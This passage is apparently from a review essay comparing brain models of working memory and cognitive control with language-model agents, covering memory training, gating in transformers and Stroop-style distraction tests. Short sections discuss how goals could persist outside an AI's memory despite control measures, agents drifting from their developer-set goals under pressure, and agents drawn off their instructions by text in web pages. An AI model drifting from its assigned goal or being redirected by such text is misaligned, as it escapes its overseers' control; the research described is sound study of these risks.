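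Long jobs also outgrow the context window, so agents write notes, summaries and memory files. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) calls this "language memory" and distinguishes it from memory held as vectors or in the weights. Some systems store written reflections on past errors and retrieve them when a similar error occurs. Storage of this kind is deliberate, since the model or the surrounding program selects what to write. If a summary replaces the original text and omits one of the user's conditions, the agent cannot recover that condition unless a copy exists elsewhere. Keeping the full text in context avoids this risk. A memory file is more like long-term memory, because it keeps its contents safely but has no effect until the agent reads it.

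| | PBWM | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal is stored | An active pattern in a prefrontal stripe | Text in the context window, sometimes also a file |
| What decides what enters the store | Learned input gates in the basal ganglia | For the window, almost nothing; for notes and summaries, the model or the program around it |
| What protects the stored goal | A closed gate and self-sustaining activity | The text stays the same until the program removes or summarises it |
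| What decides which content acts | Learned output gates, in later versions | Attention, which the model computes afresh for each token |
| What trained these parts | Reward prediction errors for the gates; association and output errors for the cortical layers | Prediction of human text, then usually demonstrations and reward |

### Gates in a trained transformer

Ordinary transformers don't have PBWM's gates built in, but training might produce something like them. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues tested this in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024). The team included Michael Frank, who developed PBWM with O'Reilly. Their network reads a series of entries, each containing the name of one of two registers, a symbol, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. For each entry, the network must report whether the symbol matches the one already in that register.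 As in the 1-2-AX task, it has to update one item while keeping another.

The transformer had only two layers, with two attention heads each. Traylor and colleagues trained it on 100,000 sequences, and the network they analysed answered every test item correctly. Its first layer gathered each entry into a single representation. In the second layer, 86.8% of the attention went to entries marked "store" and only 0.4% to entries marked "ignore".

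They then edited the network's internal signals. When they gave a stored entry the key it would have had if marked "ignore", attention moved away from that entry in every case. When they changed the query to match a question about the other register, the network compared the symbol with that register's contents instead. They conclude that keys work as input gates and queries as output gates.

The transformer functions like PBWM but stores information differently. A closed gate in PBWM keeps a symbol out of memory, whereas a symbol the transformer ignores stays in its context, with a key that later queries do not match. Symbols that have since been replaced also stay in the context, so the transformer has to find the latest one stored in a register. PBWM keeps only one symbol in each register, so it can work with a small memory, while the transformer needs room for the whole sequence.

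Training does not always produce gates. Of twenty further networks that started from different random weights, five had perfect scores and the rest scored between 94% and 99.99%. Many of the imperfect networks failed the editing tests, one scoring only 49%, so they probably relied on some other strategy. The networks were also trained on correct answers rather than reward, so the experiment shows that attention can implement gating, but not that reward alone would teach it to. Traylor and colleagues did not test longer sequences or new symbols, and they cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which similar transformers learned a task with one register but struggled outside the range of their training.

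Later authors have drawn different lessons from such comparisons. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents indirect evidence that people use shared neural mechanisms to learn from examples held in mind and to combine familiar ideas in new ways. The prefrontal cortex is important for both, and language models also learn from examples in their context without changing their weights. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues instead that a transformer resembles the hippocampus, and that working memory and reward-gated control need separate modules. Seol's main evidence is that brain regions with different functions also differ in their cell structure. This evidence about brains does not rule out that uniform parts could learn different roles, as the two layers of Traylor's network did.

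*A Miniature Brain Transformer* (2026) does add such modules. One adjusts how strongly new information enters, depending on how widely attention is spread. Another, named after the prefrontal cortex, keeps a running average of earlier states. This average provides a slowly changing context, but new content enters only in part and old content gradually fades, which is the weakness that led modellers to use gates.

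### What pretraining contributes

Developers first train the model behind a deployed agent to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and only later train it with reward. People wrote most of this text, which includes recipes, project plans, and reports of software faults and their fixes. A model that can infer what a writer is trying to do will better predict the writer's next step, so even this first stage of training favours representing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that an AI might acquire human goals and ways of thinking just by learning to complete text.

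Pretraining also largely removes the circular problem in the corridor, where storing the cue and using it each earn no reward without the other. When a pretrained model reads in its context that the food is on the left, it does not have to learn to store this. It has also learned from text what people do with such information, so it has almost nothing left to learn from reward.

On harder tasks, reward can teach more, but it needs some successes to start from. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. The learning signal for attempt i is its reward minus the average for the group:

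Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

The average replaces the critic's prediction. If every attempt fails, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. An untrained network that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular three-token answer once in 10¹⁵ attempts on average.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used reward to improve a pretrained model's reasoning in R1-Zero, released in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model became much better at mathematical problems and wrote longer reasoning, in which it checked and revised its own steps, although nobody had rewarded those steps directly. But it could already write mathematics and computer code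 when this training began. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that reward can strengthen and organise abilities that come from pretraining, but it provides little evidence about what a network could learn from reward without those abilities.

### Training a model to manage its own memory

Reward can also teach a pretrained model what to keep in memory. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a question and a document too long to read at once. The model reads about 5,000 tokens at a time and, after each part, replaces its 1,024-token memory with a new one. It does not see that part again. At the end, it answers from the memory and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

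Training uses the group average described above and gives every memory update in an attempt the same learning signal. In a failed attempt, a careful update is therefore penalized as much as the update that lost the answer. Only comparison across many attempts can distinguish the two.

This crude method worked well. The larger of two models, with 14 billion weights, was trained on documents of about 60,000 tokens. It answered 80.5% of questions correctly when the documents had 7,000 tokens and 71.1% when they had 3.5 million. A model of the same size, built to read up to a million tokens at once, scored 60.2% at 7,000 tokens and zero at 896,000. The scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions for each length, so differences of a few points mean little.

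Even so, the memory must be very stable. A document of 3.5 million tokens requires about 700 updates, and a fact at a random position has to survive half of them on average. If lost facts explained the whole drop in accuracy, each update would lose a needed fact only about once in 2,800 times. Much of this performance depended on reward. Without it, the same procedure still beat reading the whole document at once, but accuracy fell substantially as the documents grew longer.

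*MEM1* applies a similar idea to an agent that searches for information. After each search, the model writes an "internal state" that combines its reasoning and its notes, and the program deletes the previous state and the old search results. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on pairs of questions, rewarding it only for correct answers, then tested it on up to 16 questions at once. With 16, it answered 1.97 correctly on average, compared with 0.567 for a model twice its size that kept all its earlier text and search results. The smaller model's longest context was about a quarter as long as the larger model's.

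The model still got about 88% of the 16 questions wrong, perhaps partly because it had at most 20 turns and many of the questions needed two searches. With two questions, the larger model did slightly better, answering an average of 0.732 correctly against 0.709, so the trained memory had an advantage only when the context became crowded.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the procedure helps without the training. A standard 7-billion-weight model that kept everything averaged 0.165 correct answers out of 16. It averaged 0.396 when the program made it use MEM1's notes and deletions, against 1.97 for the model trained with reward. The comparison with the trained model is not exact, because that model started from a version that had not yet learned to follow instructions. On a shopping task, the same procedure without training lowered GPT-4o's score from 25.5 to 13.8, so discarding most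 of what happens can lower performance if the model has not learned what to keep.

The trained model also developed strategies that nobody had specified. It kept separate notes for each question, and when it made no progress on one, it moved to another. Training with reward worked better than training on examples from GPT-4o. On single questions, the model trained with reward answered 41% correctly, while the one trained on examples answered 30% correctly.

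Several successors extend the approach. *Mem-α* (2025) uses reward to teach an agent to choose among several memory tools and types of memory. *Learning to Remember* (2026) trains memory agents for reasoning over long contexts. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) uses reward to train a coding agent to use the file operations it already knows as a memory. The recent systems Mem-T and Memory-R2 aim to improve credit assignment, Mem-T by giving rewards more often and Memory-R2 by dividing credit more fairly. All these methods need a reward, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that many open-ended tasks lack a clear one.

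MemAgent and MEM1 are the language-model systems most similar to PBWM, because reward trains them to update a small memory store. However, in both systems the program shows the model the original question at every step, so the model learns which evidence to keep for a goal but never has to keep the goal itself in memory. In the 1-2-AX task, PBWM has to hold the digit that determines the current target in the same kind of memory as everything else.

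### Whether a goal needs a persistent state

Bengio and colleagues address the opposite problem of how to build an AI without goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything. One of their measures to stop agency from emerging is to give it no persistent recurrence, either internal or external. They argue that an agent can pursue a goal over time only if some state carries over from one step to the next.

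A language model that answers one question and then starts again from an empty context carries nothing over. When a program feeds the model's outputs back to it, the state persists in text external to the network, so the agent can pursue a goal for hours even though the network keeps no record of it between calls.

The corridor supports the argument, since no agent without a stored bit can beat chance there. But some goals do not need such a store. The CoinRun agents in the goal misgeneralisation experiments had no recurrence, yet they still reached the end of each level, because training had built the tendency into their weights and the screen showed them where they were. An agent's surroundings can also hold its goal. Someone who opens a half-finished program can often tell what to do next, and so could a new copy of a model with an empty context. A persistent state is therefore necessary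 only when neither the weights nor the present situation indicates the goal. To remove every route by which a goal could persist, designers would have to control what an AI can change in its surroundings as well as what it remembers.

### The prefrontal cortex argument

In *Deep Learning Needs a Prefrontal Cortex* (2020), Jacob Russin, Randall O'Reilly and Yoshua Bengio argued that neural networks need executive functions like those the prefrontal cortex provides. Russin's *Compositionality and Cognitive Control in Neural Networks* (2023) develops the idea that cognitive control could be a useful inductive bias, a built-in feature that makes some solutions easier to learn. It might help a network combine familiar parts in new ways, as people do when they hear an invented verb and immediately understand what it means to do it twice.

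Russin left open the possibility that ordinary networks could learn such structure. The same dissertation reports that it emerged in networks trained on mathematical problems, and that transformers became more systematic when grammatical roles guided their attention. A bias can help without being necessary, particularly if a network has much more data to learn from.

In *Beyond Scaling*, Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) compare large language models to people with prefrontal damage, who still speak fluently and know many facts but cannot carry out a plan with several steps. They argue that more pretraining will not fix this weakness in the models, and that developers must build an executive layer around the model to break down goals, manage memory and choose tools. They also want a separate module, modelled on the brain's anterior cingulate cortex, to detect conflicts and errors. This is a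 position paper, and it mainly argues that personal agents should run on users' own devices.

The length of the tasks that agents now complete counts against the comparison with patients. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for a task that an agent completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR had revised its set of tasks in between. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, and it described its June 2026 figures as not robust.

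Long tasks leave little room for uncorrected mistakes. Tian and colleagues say that agent tasks commonly take 50 to 100 actions. To finish a 100-action task half the time, an agent needs a 99.3% chance of avoiding or repairing a fatal error at each step, if errors are equally likely at every step. Such reliability is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are generally unable to carry out plans.

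However, the time horizon does not show where the ability comes from. METR tests agents, which combine a model with a program that runs its tools, so part of the improvement could come from a better executive layer. The models have also been trained extensively with reward after pretraining, so Tian and colleagues could be right that pretraining alone is not enough, even if developers do not need to build the missing control by hand. The MEM1 results suggest that both the executive layer and reward training matter, since the designers chose when to delete old text and the model learned through reward what to write down beforehand.

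A long task also does not always require much cognitive control. If everything in the context window supports the same task, an agent can work through it without overriding a stronger response.

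## How easily language models are drawn from the task by a stimulus

An agent needs cognitive control when something in view triggers a different response from the one its task requires. Researchers measure this control in a language model by putting the competing response into the prompt. Most have adapted tests that psychologists designed for people, rewriting them as text.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 such tests to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from 23 families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and had from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. All but three had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Hou and colleagues compared the answers with published data from people who had taken the original tests.

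### Stroop interference in text

A text prompt cannot show ink colour, so the Stroop task paired each colour word with a label for its colour, and the models had to report the label.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when word and colour agree | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Correct when word and colour conflict | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Answered with the word when they conflict | 37.6% | 4.2% |

Conflict lowered the models' accuracy by 37 percentage points, compared with 5 for people. The distracting word accounted for about 84% of the models' errors on conflict trials, so few of those errors were random guesses.

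The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters behaved much more like people. They answered with the word 9 points more often than people did, compared with 33 points more often across all 54 models. Conflict reduced their accuracy by about 4 points more than it reduced people's, with an interval from −3 to 14, so they may not have been more distractible than people. However, an analysis of the whole panel found no reliable relation between size and interference, and nine models are too few to determine whether one exists.

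Other tests of control gave different results. In the flanker task, where the model reports the direction of the middle arrow in a row, conflict from the surrounding arrows lowered the models' scores by 12.5 points and people's by 5.9, but the difference was not reliable. In the go/no-go task, the model must respond to one colour word but not to another. Models wrongly responded on 25.4% of no-go trials, close to the 21.4% in people, though the nine largest models never did.

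Psychologists group these three tests together because they seem to measure control over responses. Hou and colleagues checked whether such groupings improve predictions of a new model family's scores after accounting for general ability. The improvement was small and unreliable, and about 15% of random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. A model's Stroop score is therefore weak evidence about its general cognitive control.

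### Memory tests with nothing to remember

In the 2-back task, the model must indicate whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. This tests working memory in people because each letter disappears before the next appears. Hou and colleagues left the numbered letters and the model's earlier answers in the prompt, so both were always available to the model.

The models still did badly. They reported a match for 32.8% of ordinary letters that did not match, compared with 7.1% in people. They also barely distinguished true matches from lures, letters that had appeared recently but in the wrong position. People reported a match 37 percentage points more often for true matches than for lures, but the models only 5 points more often. Larger models did no better on false matches. Those with 27 billion parameters or more reported them 35 points more often than people did.

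The digit span test measures copying and manipulation separately. The models repeated nine digits in order correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 32.7% for people. They repeated three digits backwards correctly 61.1% of the time, compared with 96.1% for people. The digits were in the models' input in both cases, but only the second task required reordering them.

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) describe a similar contrast in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*. They tested ten models on seven tasks and suggest that language models may lack attentional control and cognitive flexibility. This would make it hard for the models to inhibit automatic responses and to adapt when the relevant information changes.

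### Distraction or misunderstanding

A model that misunderstands the instructions can look like one that cannot follow them. According to Hou and colleagues, Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis (2025) found in *Do language models understand the cognitive tasks given to them?* that some failures on n-back tasks can come from misunderstanding the task rather than from limited capacity. For example, a model might report a match whenever a letter has appeared anywhere earlier in the sequence. It would then accept every lure and many ordinary letters, much as the models in the 2-back test did, even though it had forgotten nothing and no stimulus had distracted it.

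Gong and Zhang investigate a different explanation in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*. They suspect that models do worse on n-back tasks as the number of places back increases because of a limit imposed by the attention mechanism itself, and they trained simple transformers on the task to find out. This training makes misunderstood instructions a less likely cause of failure, but it also makes the networks less like a general model that first encounters the task in a prompt.

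Misunderstanding could also explain part of the Stroop result. The 37.6% average could mean that every model named the distracting word on about a third of the conflict trials, or that about a third of the models misread the task as naming the word and did so every time. When Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only models that did better than chance on the easy trials, the excess interference remained. But they point out that a model can pass the easy trials by reading the word, because the word and colour match.

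The text version also replaces the ink colour with a written label, so the word no longer has an obvious advantage from practice, as it did over ink colours. Some of the errors may come from confusion about which of the two written items to report. Nobody has given the text versions to people, so we do not know how much of the gap comes from the new format.

Conflict mostly affects people by slowing their responses, but the text tests record only accuracy. A model that answers with a single word cannot take longer over a difficult item, because it does the same amount of computation for each token.

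### Words in pictures

Models that accept images can do the Stroop test with words shown in colour. The simplest of these models, such as CLIP, measure how well a picture fits a caption. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP on 23,338 pictures of colour words, with varied backgrounds and brightness. CLIP identified the word in 99.5% of the pictures and the ink colour in only 15.9%. CLIP does not follow instructions, so this result indicates that the word dominates when no task representation favours the ink colour. The result resembles the behaviour of the Stroop network with its task units switched off.

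Models that can follow instructions are less one-sided. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested models on pictures whose text either fitted or conflicted with the rest of the image, and conflict lowered accuracy across the models. When the text conflicted with an object, the models averaged 82.0% on questions about the text and 72.1% on questions about the object, and 35 of 47 models clearly did better on the text. When a word conflicted with a colour, however, most models did about equally well on both. The stronger response therefore depends on which two features conflict, as it did for the people who learned colour words as names for shapes.

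Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan showed chat models lists of colour words. Digital Today reports that they tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. According to *AI fails classic attention test*, a PNAS Nexus press release about the study, they showed Claude a picture of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, without any instructions. Claude identified it as a Stroop test and listed the words with their colours, but got only seven of the ten right. It evidently knew what the test was about, so misunderstanding does not explain the three errors. Distraction might, but so might poor colour vision, and a single conversation is only an illustration.

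The press release also reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all from 2025. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to small or old models, although later models may do better.

### A familiar word with a new meaning

A distraction can also affect a model without changing its answer. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measured this by giving familiar words new meanings. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and the model has to complete a sentence with a word related to "doctor". The glossary makes "forest" the right answer, while the ordinary meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital". A control prompt defines a more neutral word, such as "class", as "forest" and asks about that word. Both prompts have the same two possible answers, so any difference comes from the familiar meaning of "doctor".

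The score for each prompt is

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

and the interference is the score with a neutral word minus the score with "doctor". For one version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, S was 16.78 for "class" and 8.03 for "doctor". The model therefore considered "forest" about 19 million times as likely as "hospital" in the control prompt, but only about 3,000 times as likely after the redefinition of "doctor". It would almost certainly have preferred the right word in both cases, and a test of accuracy would have found no interference.

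Wang tested 11 model versions with 1 to 9 billion parameters and found interference on average in all of them. The average ranged from 1.31 to 2.71, which reduces the advantage of the right answer by a factor of about 4 to 15. Interference was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. It was smallest, at 1.16, when the new meaning was the opposite of the old one, as in "small means big". Wang considers this case the closest equivalent of the Stroop task.

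Cohen and colleagues' Stroop network implies that a stronger competing response should interfere more. Wang tested this by first asking models for a word related to "doctor" without any redefinition. The more strongly a model preferred "hospital" in that case, the more interference the redefinition produced. This held for three of the four kinds of redefinition but not for opposites.

Wang also looked for the source of the interference inside five of the smallest models, using only opposites. Wang ran the conflict prompt but copied in the network's activity from the control prompt at three places: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the same word in the question. This restored between 92% and 106% of the advantage the right answer had lost. That figure alone is not very informative, because copying activity where the two prompts contain different words can amount to replacing one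 word with the other.

The new meaning, which is the same word in both prompts, is the more revealing place. When Wang took the activity there from an unrelated item and left the other two replacements unchanged, recovery fell in every case. The familiar answer still lost support, but the right answer lost much more than it had when all three replacements came from the matching control prompt. In these models, then, recovery required strong support for the temporary meaning as well as a weaker distraction. The task units in the Stroop network similarly strengthen the pathway for the required response without suppressing the other.

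### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as an agent that had to reach a goal square in a grid, one move at a time. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text and could reason before answering.

In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The experimenters then removed the door, which made the key useless and the task easier. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

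The second figure is based on few moves, because about 97% of the agent's moves were optimal and it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. Some wrong moves would also have led towards the key by chance. A third version gives better evidence that the key attracted the agent. Two equally short routes led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no preference would do so about half the time. The tested agent reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key, 71.4% against 75.5%, but with about a hundred runs each, the difference could be due to chance.

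Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt competed with an association from training, because keys usually mean progress in games. This would be the same kind of conflict as in the Stroop task. But the prompt also explained what the key symbol meant, which a model might reasonably treat as a hint that the key matters. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' chest-and-key game also collected keys they did not need, but they had learned to do so from reward and had no written goal that could have overridden the tendency.

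In separate grids without keys, the team used probes to test what the network represented. A probe that could detect complex patterns identified the contents of about 70% of squares, while a simple linear probe identified at most 39.1%. The better probe placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest grids. The map could be decoded with 75% accuracy before the model began to reason, but only 60% just before it acted. Over the same period, accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

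On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the agent and goal had been where the probe placed them on this blurred map. A wrong move can therefore be a sensible step towards a goal whose position the network represents badly. However, two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal in an open grid, so some of these matches would occur by chance. When the experimenters altered activity in a single layer at the places where the probes could read the map, the agent's choices did not change, so it is unclear how much the agent uses the information the probes found.

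### Acting on what is still in view

The corridor task requires an agent to combine what it sees now with what it saw earlier. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar by covering their grids with fog, which lifted permanently from any square the agent came close enough to see. They also gave the model the full history of its positions and moves, so it could see on the map which passages were dead ends and read in the history where it had been.

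GPT-OSS-20B still walked into walls, revisited places for no reason and entered passages it had already seen were dead ends. More reasoning did not help. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, rarely mentioned backtracking in its reasoning. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model of late 2025, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. The team calls its reasoning "tunnel vision" because it considered its present position and almost never its past actions.

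These are informal observations without success rates, and the researchers dropped this part of the experiment because of the difficulties. They suspect that the models had not trained on similar problems and that practice in mathematics and programming does not transfer to mazes. The models behaved much like agents without memory, even though all the information was in the context window.

### Losing a goal and keeping one too long

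Distraction can build up gradually over a long task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in the developer's instructions, then pressured them towards a competing one. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. But all the models drifted to some extent, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the context became longer.

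This suggests that an agent's record of its own actions can become a stimulus. Each action the agent takes for the competing objective adds an example to the context window, and a model trained to continue text may then produce more actions like it. The original instruction remains in the context but makes up a shrinking share of it. The evidence is a correlation in models from 2024, so it supports this mechanism but does not establish it.

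An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by persisting with a choice that is no longer the best. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, studied a related tendency by letting models choose their own goals. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions to brew and guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients. Some recipes contained parts of others, so learning an easy potion could help with a hard one. A surprise test at the end covered all the potions.

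The 175 people in the original experiment gradually explored and learned different potions. Most of the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either found one recipe and kept brewing it or did surprisingly badly. Asking some models to reason step by step brought only limited improvement. Molinaro and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 play the on-screen version people had used, and this did not change their conclusions.

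A model that repeats one successful recipe may be acting sensibly. Players did not know about the final test and earned nothing extra for learning more recipes, so brewing one potion correctly every time gives a perfect score until the test. The experiment shows a strong tendency to stay with what has worked, but not that a model would continue once another goal was clearly better. To test that, an experimenter would have to make the chosen potion worthless partway through, as in outcome devaluation.

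Many models showed a cruder kind of persistence in Hou and colleagues' wagering test, where they classified strings of letters and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 made the same bet every time. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters classified 86.7% of the strings correctly but always bet low. Hou and colleagues also repeated the test on the 51 models that answered without reasoning, labelling the two bets A and B and then swapping the labels. Thirty of these models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time in both arrangements, so their choices depended mainly on the label and little on what the bet would bring.

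### Storage, selection or training

Lost information explains little of this. The letters in the 2-back test, the glossary in Wang's prompts and the dead ends in the fog were all still in the text when the models made errors or lost confidence in the right answer. PBWM protects a goal by closing an input gate to keep distractions out of memory, but that would not have helped here, because the relevant information was still in the text. Storage may still matter in longer jobs, when the program has to delete or summarise old text.

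The problem seems to lie mostly in making the right part of the context determine the model's response. Confidence ratings are another example. When a model answers a question with two options, the probabilities it gives them are a hidden measure of its confidence. Hou and colleagues found that, in 41 models, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than people's confidence ratings do, while the confidence the models stated in words did much worse. The networks contained useful information about their own accuracy, but it had little effect on the confidence they reported.

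Three models in CogBattery wrote out their reasoning before they answered: Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 14 billion. They were the only models that distinguished true matches from lures in the 2-back test better than people did, and the only ones to reach 80% accuracy when matches and non-matches counted equally. Several of the models that answered at once were much larger. Reasoning gives a model more steps in which to select the right letter. It can write down the letter two places back and then compare it with the current one, and each of these steps is easy. The difference between the two groups is clear, but three models are a small sample.

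Reasoning does not always help. De Langis and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often do not fully make up for weak control, though they think such models may do so in future. The grid agent reasoned before every move and still went for the useless key. In the fog, reasoning more about the current square did not lead the models to consider the squares they had already seen. A model has to direct its reasoning to the relevant part of the context, which is the same selection problem.

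Training creates the strong response, such as reading a word or collecting a key, and can also teach a model to override it. Wang found less interference in models trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with this. The grid agent's good performance when the key was necessary also fits, since keys in games and stories usually open doors.

The abstract of Patel, Wang and Fan's paper, reprinted by Neuroscience News, instead attributes the weakness to the transformer's design, which has attention but no explicit architecture for the executive control of attention that humans use to resolve conflicts. Lacking such a part could make control harder to learn. But the largest models in CogBattery were also transformers, and they made no false responses in the go/no-go task and showed little excess interference in the Stroop task. These results are hard to explain if transformers need a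 separate control module to resolve conflict at all.

These tests mainly identify situations to check in deployed agents. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so their averages do not apply to the systems most people use, and the frontier models in the other studies are older than those in use in late 2026. Most of the tests also score a single immediate answer, whereas a deployed agent usually reasons before it acts and can correct itself when a command fails. A deployed agent also reads web pages, error messages and files that nobody designed to fit its task. If a familiar-looking prompt drew an agent with access to real accounts away from its instructions, it could do more damage than an agent that loses a few moves collecting a useless key.
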